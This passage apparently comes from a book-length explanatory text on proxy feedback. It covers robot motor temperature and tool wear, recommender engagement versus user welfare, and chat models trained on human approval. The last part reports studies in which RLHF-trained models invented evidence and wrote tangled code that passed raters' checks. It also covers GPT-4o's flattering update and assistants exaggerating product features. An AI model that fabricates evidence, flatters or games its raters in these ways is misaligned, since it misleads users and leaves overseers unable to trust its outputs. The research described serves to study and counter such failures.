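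The Go2-W is a Go2 with wheels for feet. Under the manufacturer's controller, its legs gradually spread as it rolled forwards, and the hip motors worked harder and harder to hold them. The team trained a policy that regularly lifts the feet, which lets the legs return to their original position. Each controller then drove the robot outdoors at 1 metre per second in about 28 °C. With the manufacturer's controller, the hottest motor reached 84 °C after 34 minutes and the robot shut down. With the new policy, the hottest motor levelled off at around 60 °C, and the robot was still running when the test ended after 51 minutes.

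The table gives the average squared torque per motor, in newton metres squared, for each type of joint:

| Joint | Manufacturer's controller | Foot-lifting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hip | 20.5 | 7.8 |
| Thigh | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| Calf | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| Wheel | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Total | 40.3 | 46.3 |

The new policy's total squared torque was 15% higher, so a penalty on that total would have favoured the controller that overheated. These torques are estimates from the motor controllers, but the change at the hips is large.

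Equal torque would not have been the right target either, because the thigh motors stayed within a safe temperature even after taking on almost as much load as the hips had carried before. Matsuzawa and colleagues suggest that the hip motors cool poorly because they sit inside the body. In the network that Ségas and colleagues fitted to the ordinary Go2, the hip motors lose heat to the air less than half as readily as the thigh and calf motors, which supports this. A watt of heat is therefore more likely to overheat a hip motor than a thigh motor, although it drains the battery equally in both.

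### Wear

Very little measured data exists on how trained policies wear out a robot's gears and joints. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) reports some observations from a robot that learns to play video games by moving a real joystick. The plastic gears in its motors wore out after extended use, so the team switched to metal ones. Then the joystick wore out, which surprised them because people use the same model for long periods without trouble. They blamed jerky movements caused by the motors' default settings, so they smoothed the motion. They also added a reflex that briefly cuts a motor's torque when its current gets too high. After these changes, the robot ran for weeks with no significant wear.

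These repair notes are useful but contain no wear rates. Also, the jerkiness came from the motor settings, not from anything the policy had learned.

Other research assumes a pattern of wear instead of measuring it. *RUL-Aware RRT* (2026), which plans movements to spread wear between joints, gives each healthy simulated joint 1,000 units of life and uses a formula to subtract from them. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) compares policies on robots with different numbers of degraded joints. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) represents worn gears and bearings by adding friction, looseness and flexibility to the joints. These methods can help a robot cope with worn parts, but a developer can't use them to find out how much a particular gait shortens a gearbox's life.

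The best measurements concern tools. Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, had a robot arm push a 2 kg object and open a door with 3D-printed tools, repeating each task until the tool broke. They compared a policy trained only to complete the task with one that also had a reward for making the tool last:

| Task | Task reward only | With lifespan reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
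| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | over 900 |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | over 1,900 |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 |

The numbers are successful uses before failure, averaged over three trials. "Over" means the team stopped testing before the tool broke. They cut small notches in the tools to make them fail sooner, so the ratios matter more than the totals. A rater who watched the door open once could not have told which tool would break after about 600 uses.

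No sensor measures a tool's remaining life, so the team estimated it by simulating the stress in each small part of the tool. Their estimate uses Miner's rule, a standard formula for fatigue:

damage = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of times the part undergoes a particular stress level, and N₁ is the number of times it could undergo that level before failing. In theory, the part fails when its damage reaches 1. If one use causes damage of 0.001, the part should last about 1,000 uses. The reward can therefore reflect a failure hundreds of episodes away, much as the predicted final temperature reflects a shutdown half an hour away.

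The number of load cycles a part survives, N, falls steeply as stress rises, in proportion to stress^(−b), where b depends on the material. If b were 5, doubling the stress would cut the part's life to 1/32. A few hard impacts can therefore do more damage than a lot of gentle use, even if the average force is the same.

The tool fails at its weakest part, just as the robot shuts down because of its hottest motor. Wu and colleagues also trained a policy to minimise torque where the arm holds the tool. This policy extended the life of some tools but did poorly with one of the four shapes, because the contact point that needed the least torque put the most stress on a weak part.

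Their method needs a detailed model of the tool's shape and material, and it can't update the estimate from live measurements. The team could check its predictions cheaply by breaking printed plastic, but checking a similar estimate for a robot's own joints would mean running gearboxes until they failed.

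## Clicks, watch time and regret in recommender systems

People usually choose an online video by its title and thumbnail, the small picture that advertises it, before they have seen any of the video itself. A click is a judgement of the title and thumbnail, and any wasted time, disappointment or regret comes later. A *recommender system*, the software that decides which videos or posts to show each user, may still treat the click as evidence that the user wanted the video, and recommend more like it. Clicks are therefore appearance-based feedback, and users are acting as raters even if they don't know it.

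In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video whose thumbnail suggests match footage, but it shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The next video is much the same, and the fan keeps clicking until one shows the tennis. If the system counts views, each unwanted video counts as much as the one the fan wanted. Wasting the fan's time also raises the score, because the search produces more views than if the first video had shown the match.

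### From views to watch time to stars

YouTube originally designed its suggestions to produce views. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), it acknowledged that this had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. It switched to favouring videos that increased total viewing time, including whatever the viewer watched next, and then made a similar change to its search results. Views fell by 20% as soon as the suggestions changed. Some of the lost views were probably clicks like the tennis fan's, although people who watch for longer also start fewer videos.

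Watch time is a better measure than clicks because it reflects what viewers do after they click. If most people leave a video within seconds, they probably expected something else. But YouTube went further and took more viewing as a sign that viewers were happier. It also noted that more viewing meant more revenue.

Pew Research Center (2018) studied recommendations from this period with a program that started from a random video on a popular channel and followed four recommendations in a row. Across 174,117 runs, the recommended videos became progressively longer and more popular. One might expect this from a system that rewards viewing time, but people don't necessarily regret watching a long video.

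Cristos Goodrow, who wrote YouTube's 2021 account, admits he has stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. To detect this kind of regret, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only videos rated four or five towards what it calls "valued watchtime". Most viewers never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given.

The invented figures below show how the choice of measure changes which video ranks first. In this example, the system shows each video 100 times to people who might be interested, and satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watch for the same length of time.

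| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Rated 4 or 5 | Watch time | Valued watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading "match highlights" | 20 | 0.5 | 10% | 10 min | 1 min |
| Late-night compilation | 10 | 12 | 25% | 120 min | 30 min |
| Language lesson | 8 | 8 | 75% | 64 min | 48 min |
| "The Earth is flat" | 6 | 10 | 90% | 60 min | 54 min |

The misleading video ranks first by clicks, the compilation by watch time and the flat-Earth video by valued watch time, while the language lesson never ranks first. YouTube uses flat-Earth videos as an example of content that may satisfy viewers but that it doesn't want to recommend. For such cases, it has people assess videos using written guidelines, trains a system on their assessments, and demotes videos that come close to breaking its rules.

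Demoting content with hidden harms did not always reduce viewing. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

YouTube's help page for creators now lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the system's two goals, alongside helping viewers find videos they want to watch. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has argued that YouTube still puts engagement (recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments and viewing time) first. The 2021 account can't settle the dispute because it doesn't give the weight of each signal.

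### Watching more than one wants

An honest thumbnail would have solved the problem for the tennis fan, who was misled, but nobody misled Goodrow about the late-night videos. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of cases like Goodrow's, in which people's choices differ from what they want even when they know what they are choosing.

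They compare a platform that relies on clicks and watch time to a party host whose guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest would rather have the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants. Four numbers describe a session:

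- v is the average value of an item, such as a video or post, while the reflective side is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could have done instead in the same time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side wants to continue.
- p is the probability that an item triggers an impulse to continue regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

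The average session length, T, and the average benefit to the user, S, are then:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those the user then consumes on impulse, which have no value and each reduce the user's utility by W. The reflective side can foresee this, so the user stays away altogether if S would be negative.

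Suppose that v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so the user wants ten items on average:

| Moreishness, p | Unwanted items | Session length, T | Benefit, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | none, because the user stays away | 0 | 0 |

If a platform gradually made its content more moreish, sessions would nearly triple in length and then drop to nothing as users quit "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user no benefit. In this example, sessions are longest when moreishness is p = 20/21, where they average 30 items.

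Better content can also lengthen sessions. If p stayed at 0 and q rose to about 0.947, sessions would again average 19 items, but the benefit would be 38 instead of 11. The platform can't distinguish these cases by average session length. In the model, the platform gets this wrong even though it is trying to make its users happy, because it mistakes behaviour for preference.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it must be either more moreish, or less valuable per item and slower to satisfy. A long series of instructional videos fits the second case if one short video would have been enough, because it wastes the user's time even though nobody watches it on impulse.

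The model also gives conditions under which engagement is a good guide. If p is never above α, and the value of every item is within β of some typical value v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most:

2β × T* + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

Here T* is the session length under the best content for the user. With α and β both 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T* = 10, the loss is at most about 2.3, compared with a benefit of around 20. Engagement therefore works well for "salad", but a platform has to find out whether its content is of that kind.

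Surveys can help with this even when they get too few answers to rank every item. A platform could ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. In the third row of the table, users would say 10 items and the log would show 19. The platform could also check whether satisfaction rises with session length. If it rises at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish.

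However, the platform shouldn't simply minimise unwanted viewing, since people who never visit have none. Some moreish content is also more enjoyable, and may be worth a little unwanted viewing. The model's most debatable assumption is that the reflective side is always right about what is good for the user, since an enjoyable evening of unplanned viewing might be good for them too.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

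*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This list was the baseline because it reflects whom the user chose to follow, without any ranking.

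Participants then read the tweets from both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about its tone and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows the difference between the engagement-based tweets and the baseline in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
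| Wanted to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |

Overall, Twitter's ranking did slightly better than no ranking by users' own account, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. It did worse on political tweets, where it selected angrier and more hostile material. Twitter's internal experiments had found that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent would not have revealed the problem.

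The researchers also simulated a ranking based on stated preferences, choosing the ten tweets each user most wanted from the roughly twenty they had rated. The result was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. The share of tweets hostile to the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, they greatly reduced that hostility without showing users more from their own side.

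Twenty tweets is a very small pool, and Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of them. Users might welcome civil tweets from political opponents if there were any in the pool. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and people don't normally read tweets by rating twenty in a row.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also found a large gap, in a later experiment where young adults arranged their own news feeds. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered ones did, particularly at the top. Unlike in the Twitter simulation, participants' choices did not reduce their exposure to opposing political views. They didn't increase it either, although participants had said they wanted diverse perspectives, so what people say they want can also be a poor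 guide to what they choose.

### Four weeks without Facebook

A tweet-by-tweet survey can't measure how an hour a day on social media affects someone's life. One way to measure that effect is to pay people to stop using it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Of those who would accept less than $102, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate and kept the rest as a control group.

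Deactivating Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. An index of well-being, which included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by 0.09 SD, equivalent to a typical person moving from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. Several weeks after the experiment, people who had deactivated were still using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group. Deactivation also reduced an index of political polarisation by 0.16 SD and knowledge of the news by 0.19 SD. Using Facebook therefore had costs that did not show up in users' clicks, but it also helped them keep up with the news.

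About 80% of those who deactivated Facebook agreed that deactivation had been good for them. Yet the median price for giving it up for four weeks was $100, and going without it reduced the price people asked for a further four weeks by at most 14%. If regret alone determined these prices, one would expect people to stay away for much less money. Allcott and colleagues leave open which of the two conflicting measures better reflects people's welfare.

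*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found smaller effects in a larger experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers paid one group to deactivate for six weeks and the other for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations (SD) for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one review improved emotional state by 0.27 SD.

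The 2020 experiment also tracked some participants' phones. Most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The measured benefit is therefore largely the difference between these platforms and whatever people used instead, so it is weak evidence about life without a phone.

Both experiments deactivated whole accounts, which removed friends' posts and news as well as the ranking, so they can't show how much of the harm came from ranking by engagement. Experiments that changed only the ranking have had mixed results. Earlier studies with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, found that returning to chronological feeds had no measurable effect on political polarisation.

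### Videos nobody saw, and people nobody asked

Users can't click on an item that the system never shows them. If the system shows someone only late-night compilations, their clicks reveal which compilations they prefer, but not whether they would rather watch a lecture. The system has to estimate that from similar users or videos. More clicks on compilations won't correct a bad estimate, just as more labels on the same robot videos won't reveal energy use.

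One way to address this is to ask people what they would like to see. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted and built a feed from the answers. Participants preferred the new feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time, with no preference in the remaining 23%. When people instead filled in a structured form about what they wanted, their preferences were almost evenly split. It seems to take some conversation to find out what a person is missing.

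The other omission is harder to fix by asking users. Someone who enjoys a post insulting their neighbours can click on it, watch it to the end and give it five stars, while the neighbours have no say in that person's feed. In the earlier four-attribute example, "community well-being" covered this kind of harm to other people.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested rankings designed to improve relations between groups. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 users to the platforms' normal rankings or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted posts showing qualities such as curiosity or compassion, and one added posts from reliable news sources.

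On average, the alternatives reduced *affective polarisation*, dislike of the other political party relative to one's own, by 0.027 SD. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, about as much as it has recently widened over two and a half years in the United States. But users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, and the alternatives had no measurable effect on their well-being.

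Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 SD and worsened the reported experience by 0.068 SD, both the largest changes of any alternative. A platform that ranked by user satisfaction alone would probably have rejected it. Promoting constructive posts while demoting insults and outrage reduced polarisation by almost as much, 0.042 SD, without a statistically significant loss in user experience. So a ranking can benefit others without worsening the user's experience, but a platform can't learn from a satisfaction survey which of two equally pleasant rankings is better for everyone else.

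Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These changes are small enough that platforms may be able to adopt such rankings despite commercial pressure. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and the researchers measured users' attitudes towards their opponents but not how users treated them. They also could not observe what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed and people adapted their posts to it.

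### Ranking by survey answers

Platforms have been trying to give stated satisfaction a larger role. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came out of a workshop that included staff from seven major platforms, describes much unused potential and serious problems with data quantity and quality.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one such change. Facebook asks randomly selected viewers of Reels, its short videos, how well a video matches their interests. When the company's older rules for inferring interests from behaviour identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%.

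Facebook now promotes videos that the model predicts people will rate highly and demotes those it predicts they will rate poorly. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. At least by Meta's measures, improving satisfaction did not reduce engagement.

The survey model takes the main system's predictions of likes, watch time and other behaviour as inputs. It therefore works partly by reinterpreting engagement, which would be impossible if engagement were only noise. The survey question is also quite narrow, because a late-night compilation may match someone's interests perfectly and still be something they wish they had not watched.

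A second Meta experiment, reported in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), tested three other survey questions, each with more than 58,000 responses from 18 countries. They asked whether the video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more like it. Using only behaviour and background information, the researchers predicted who would come back the next day with 78% accuracy. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, but adding the one about whether the video was worth the user's time made no significant difference.

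This result is a reason to doubt that a platform pursuing next-day return will automatically avoid wasting people's time. If people come back whether or not a video was worth it, maximising return visits does little to favour videos that were. One would also expect this result from the model of impulsive users, up to the point where they quit.

For 14 days, Bakhshi and colleagues adjusted a live ranking using predicted answers to the question about returning. Visits per user rose by 0.03%, while reports of objectionable content fell by 1.36% and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%.

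All these methods depend on who answers. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video and half of them regret it. If 4% of the satisfied viewers but only 1% of the others answer a survey, the platform receives 20 good ratings and 5 bad ones, so the video appears to satisfy 80% of viewers. With 100,000 viewers, the figure would still be 80%. Both Meta projects give more weight to answers from the kinds of users who rarely respond. This corrects the error only if the unhappy viewers differ from the happy ones in something the platform records, such as age or past activity.

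YouTube holds back some of the real survey answers and checks its model's predictions against them. This is a sensible test of how well the model predicts the answers of people who respond, but it can't show whether the people who ignored the survey felt differently.

The timing of Meta's surveys is also a problem because they appear during or immediately after viewing, when users may not yet know whether they will regret the time they spent. Similarly, the shopping assistant's customers rated it highly before they learned what they had bought. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test don't establish any longer-term value to users. A platform could ask people a month later whether they were glad they had spent the time, though by then few would remember which videos they had watched.

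## Chat answers that persuade without being right

Someone who reads a chat answer may never learn that it was wrong, especially if checking it would take much longer than reading it. Training a model on readers' approval can therefore make it more accurate or make its mistakes more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which happened on two tasks with known correct answers.

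### Three minutes per question

The first task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and write an argument for its choice. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

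Both models were small, at about 7 billion parameters each, and far less capable than current ones. The team first trained them to imitate human answers and programs, then used reinforcement learning. For the questions, the team tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's earlier judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, there were too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This was a reasonable imitation of a hurried rater. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the two-test reward agreed with raters' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.63).

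New raters then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could refer to the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments, up to $9 for a program.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
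|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The last row covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase.

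Raters used the full three minutes on questions from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the other version's (558 seconds against 540), so reduced effort does not explain the result. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people do not explain it either.

### What the trained models did differently

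The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, the invented evidence was often irrelevant, and an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, the invented evidence looked relevant, and the faults in reasoning were subtler. In one case the model made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree.

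The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them harder to read and relied more on their own tests. One incorrect program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

This resembles the deceptive inflation in the software installation example, although here the evidence of failure was in front of the raters.

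Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the models only for being correct. Correctness improved, and raters accepted far fewer wrong outputs than they did after training on the imperfect rewards. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused most of the damage. But raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. When the models answered questions, the reward did not depend on how well they argued, so their arguments were often unconvincing and raters chose "not sure". A developer who compared models by approval alone might have discarded the more accurate one.

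### A reward model that never saw the story

The question-answering half of the study has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models scored arguments without access to the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which was not enough to work out the answer for 86 to 88% of questions. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, so its arguments were justifications for a fixed guess.

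They then gave the whole passage to both the model and the general reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but removed most of the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result depended on the missing text and probably also on the model or prompt.

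The original team told Chandna and colleagues that limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is true of many raters, but the paper presented the training as standard RLHF and did not mention that the reward models lacked the passage. A developer who noticed that the passage was missing would normally add it. The question-answering result is best read as an extreme case, in which the reward depended only on the appearance of an argument.

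The programming result looks stronger because its reward measured correctness, though only on two easy tests. But the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues examined this task only briefly and did not repeat either human study. Repeating both with a current model and the full text would show how much of the effect remains.

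They point out that training on human approval has already rewarded misleading answers in commercial products, through feedback from users rather than paid raters.

### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Besides flattering people, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

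The thumbs reward described in the first section was one of several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company considered thumbs data generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people may give one for a correct answer or for a pleasant one.

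The new model did well in the company's automatic tests and in a small user trial. But the trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on those clicks will also do well in a trial that counts them. The trial was therefore a poor check on the training signal, because it had the same blind spot.

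Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model felt "slightly off", but they had not been looking for flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. None of the tests required for launch measured flattery either. The company trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, it promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. These measures add information that thumbs clicks lack. But OpenAI never published an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs reward from that of the other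 changes to the model, so how much the reward contributed to the problem remains a guess.

### Approval before and after acting

Later data from a different chatbot show a similar weakness in thumbs ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, a serious risk of false beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations in a week of December 2025.

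The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average where users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values. Some of these users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say they regretted it.

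This reversal is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs to identify these cases. They also couldn't observe how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The first problem doesn't affect the other half of the finding, that users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it still rated their conversations more favourably than average. Most of these users expressed no regret, presumably because they still held the belief.

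Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train current assistants has the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the answers that the reward model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of harmful answers. The reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither reproduced the users' apparent preference nor corrected for it. Because the prompts were artificial, the result is weak evidence of how often such answers occur in practice.

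### Judging after the outcome

If people rate advice differently once they have acted on it, a developer could wait and ask them then. But waiting is slow, and letting people act on bad advice to collect a rating is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences instead. Their shopping assistant, introduced in the first section, learned as follows:

1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the assistant about three products. The assistant can see their features and the customer can't.
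2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A language model acting as a *world model*, a simulator of what happens next, reveals whether the purchase met the requirement.
4. The customer compares two such episodes and chooses the better one.
5. The developer trains the assistant on these choices in the usual way.

Without step 3, the customer has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction by exaggerating. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said none did. Exaggeration doesn't help when the rating comes after the outcome, because the simulator bases the outcome on the product rather than on what the assistant said about it.

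Liang and colleagues measured the true value of each purchase. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,200 when a suitable product was available for $900 scored 0.75. The table shows results for an assistant based on Llama-2-7B with simulated customers. Ratings are also on a scale from −1 to 1.

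| Feedback used in training | Average rating | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The customers of the first assistant were almost perfectly satisfied and would have done much better to buy nothing.

In the human study from the first section, 200 people worked through ten shopping scenarios with assistants based on Llama 3. The true value of their decisions averaged −0.16 with the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 with the one trained on hindsight. People's immediate ratings correlated significantly with the true value of their decisions only with the assistant trained on hindsight, so an honest assistant also made quick ratings more informative. The researchers assigned the participants' shopping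 requirements, and real buyers might have checked more carefully.

How far ahead the rater needs to see depends on how long the consequences last. Liang and colleagues prove that, if a rater sees N steps of the outcome, the error in comparing two assistants is at most:

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the error can be as large as 9 when N is 0. The limit falls to about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

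This formula assumes that the outcomes shown to the rater are correct. The researchers argue that errors in the simulation do less harm than errors in a customer's predictions, because nothing the assistant says can make them worse. The last row of the table supports this, since a less accurate simulator lost only a little of the benefit. But the assistant could still learn to recommend products that the simulator overrates. If the simulator never makes a television break down after a year, the rater won't see that the television is unreliable, and the assistant has no reason to warn anyone.

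The shopping task was also unusually easy to simulate, because a purchase either met a stated requirement or didn't. Simulating how someone's sister will react to a drafted message would be much harder. Users also don't learn about some outcomes. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the assistant had talked out of a good purchase would not have found out.

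### More time, more expertise, or help from AI

One objection to these results is that the raters were rushed or badly equipped. Reading a QuALITY passage at 250 words per minute takes about 15 minutes, and raters had three. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' skill, so their study can't show how much the results depend on either.

The errors in these tasks could be found. People working without a time limit supplied the correct answers in QuALITY, in groups of three to five, and wrote the tests in APPS. If raters spent fifteen minutes on each judgement instead of three, the same money would pay for only a fifth as many judgements. That may still be worthwhile if most hasty raters make the same errors.

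Expertise helped in the GPT-4o case, where some experienced testers sensed a problem that didn't show up in ordinary users' ratings. But it only helps if the developer acts on what the experts say.

AI systems could do much of the checking by breaking a task into smaller parts, writing test cases, and criticising or arguing against an answer. A simple program can also check whether a quotation appears in a passage. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered more than nine in ten QuALITY questions correctly when given the whole passage, while the hurried raters' verdicts were far less accurate. Current models should do better. But Wen and colleagues noted that most research on such help had not tested it on errors that training had made persuasive.

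Their own attempt at automatic detection shows why that matters. They trained a detector on a model's internal activity, using a method that had almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it on cue. The detector did little better than guessing on programs from their RLHF-trained model.

AI judges can also respond to appearances. Sharma and colleagues found that their AI grader sometimes gave different classifications to two answers with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". If developers used that grader as a reward, the model could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

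Even a perfect checker of text would miss some of the harms in this section. A rater with unlimited time and a good AI assistant could confirm that a drafted message to a former partner contains no false statements and still not know whether the user will regret sending it. That information doesn't exist until the user sends the message, so the developer has to simulate the outcome or ask the user later. Asking later doesn't work for users who still believe something false, because they remain satisfied. The developer needs to check the facts in those cases without relying on the user's rating.

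## Electricity and computing time behind a chat answer

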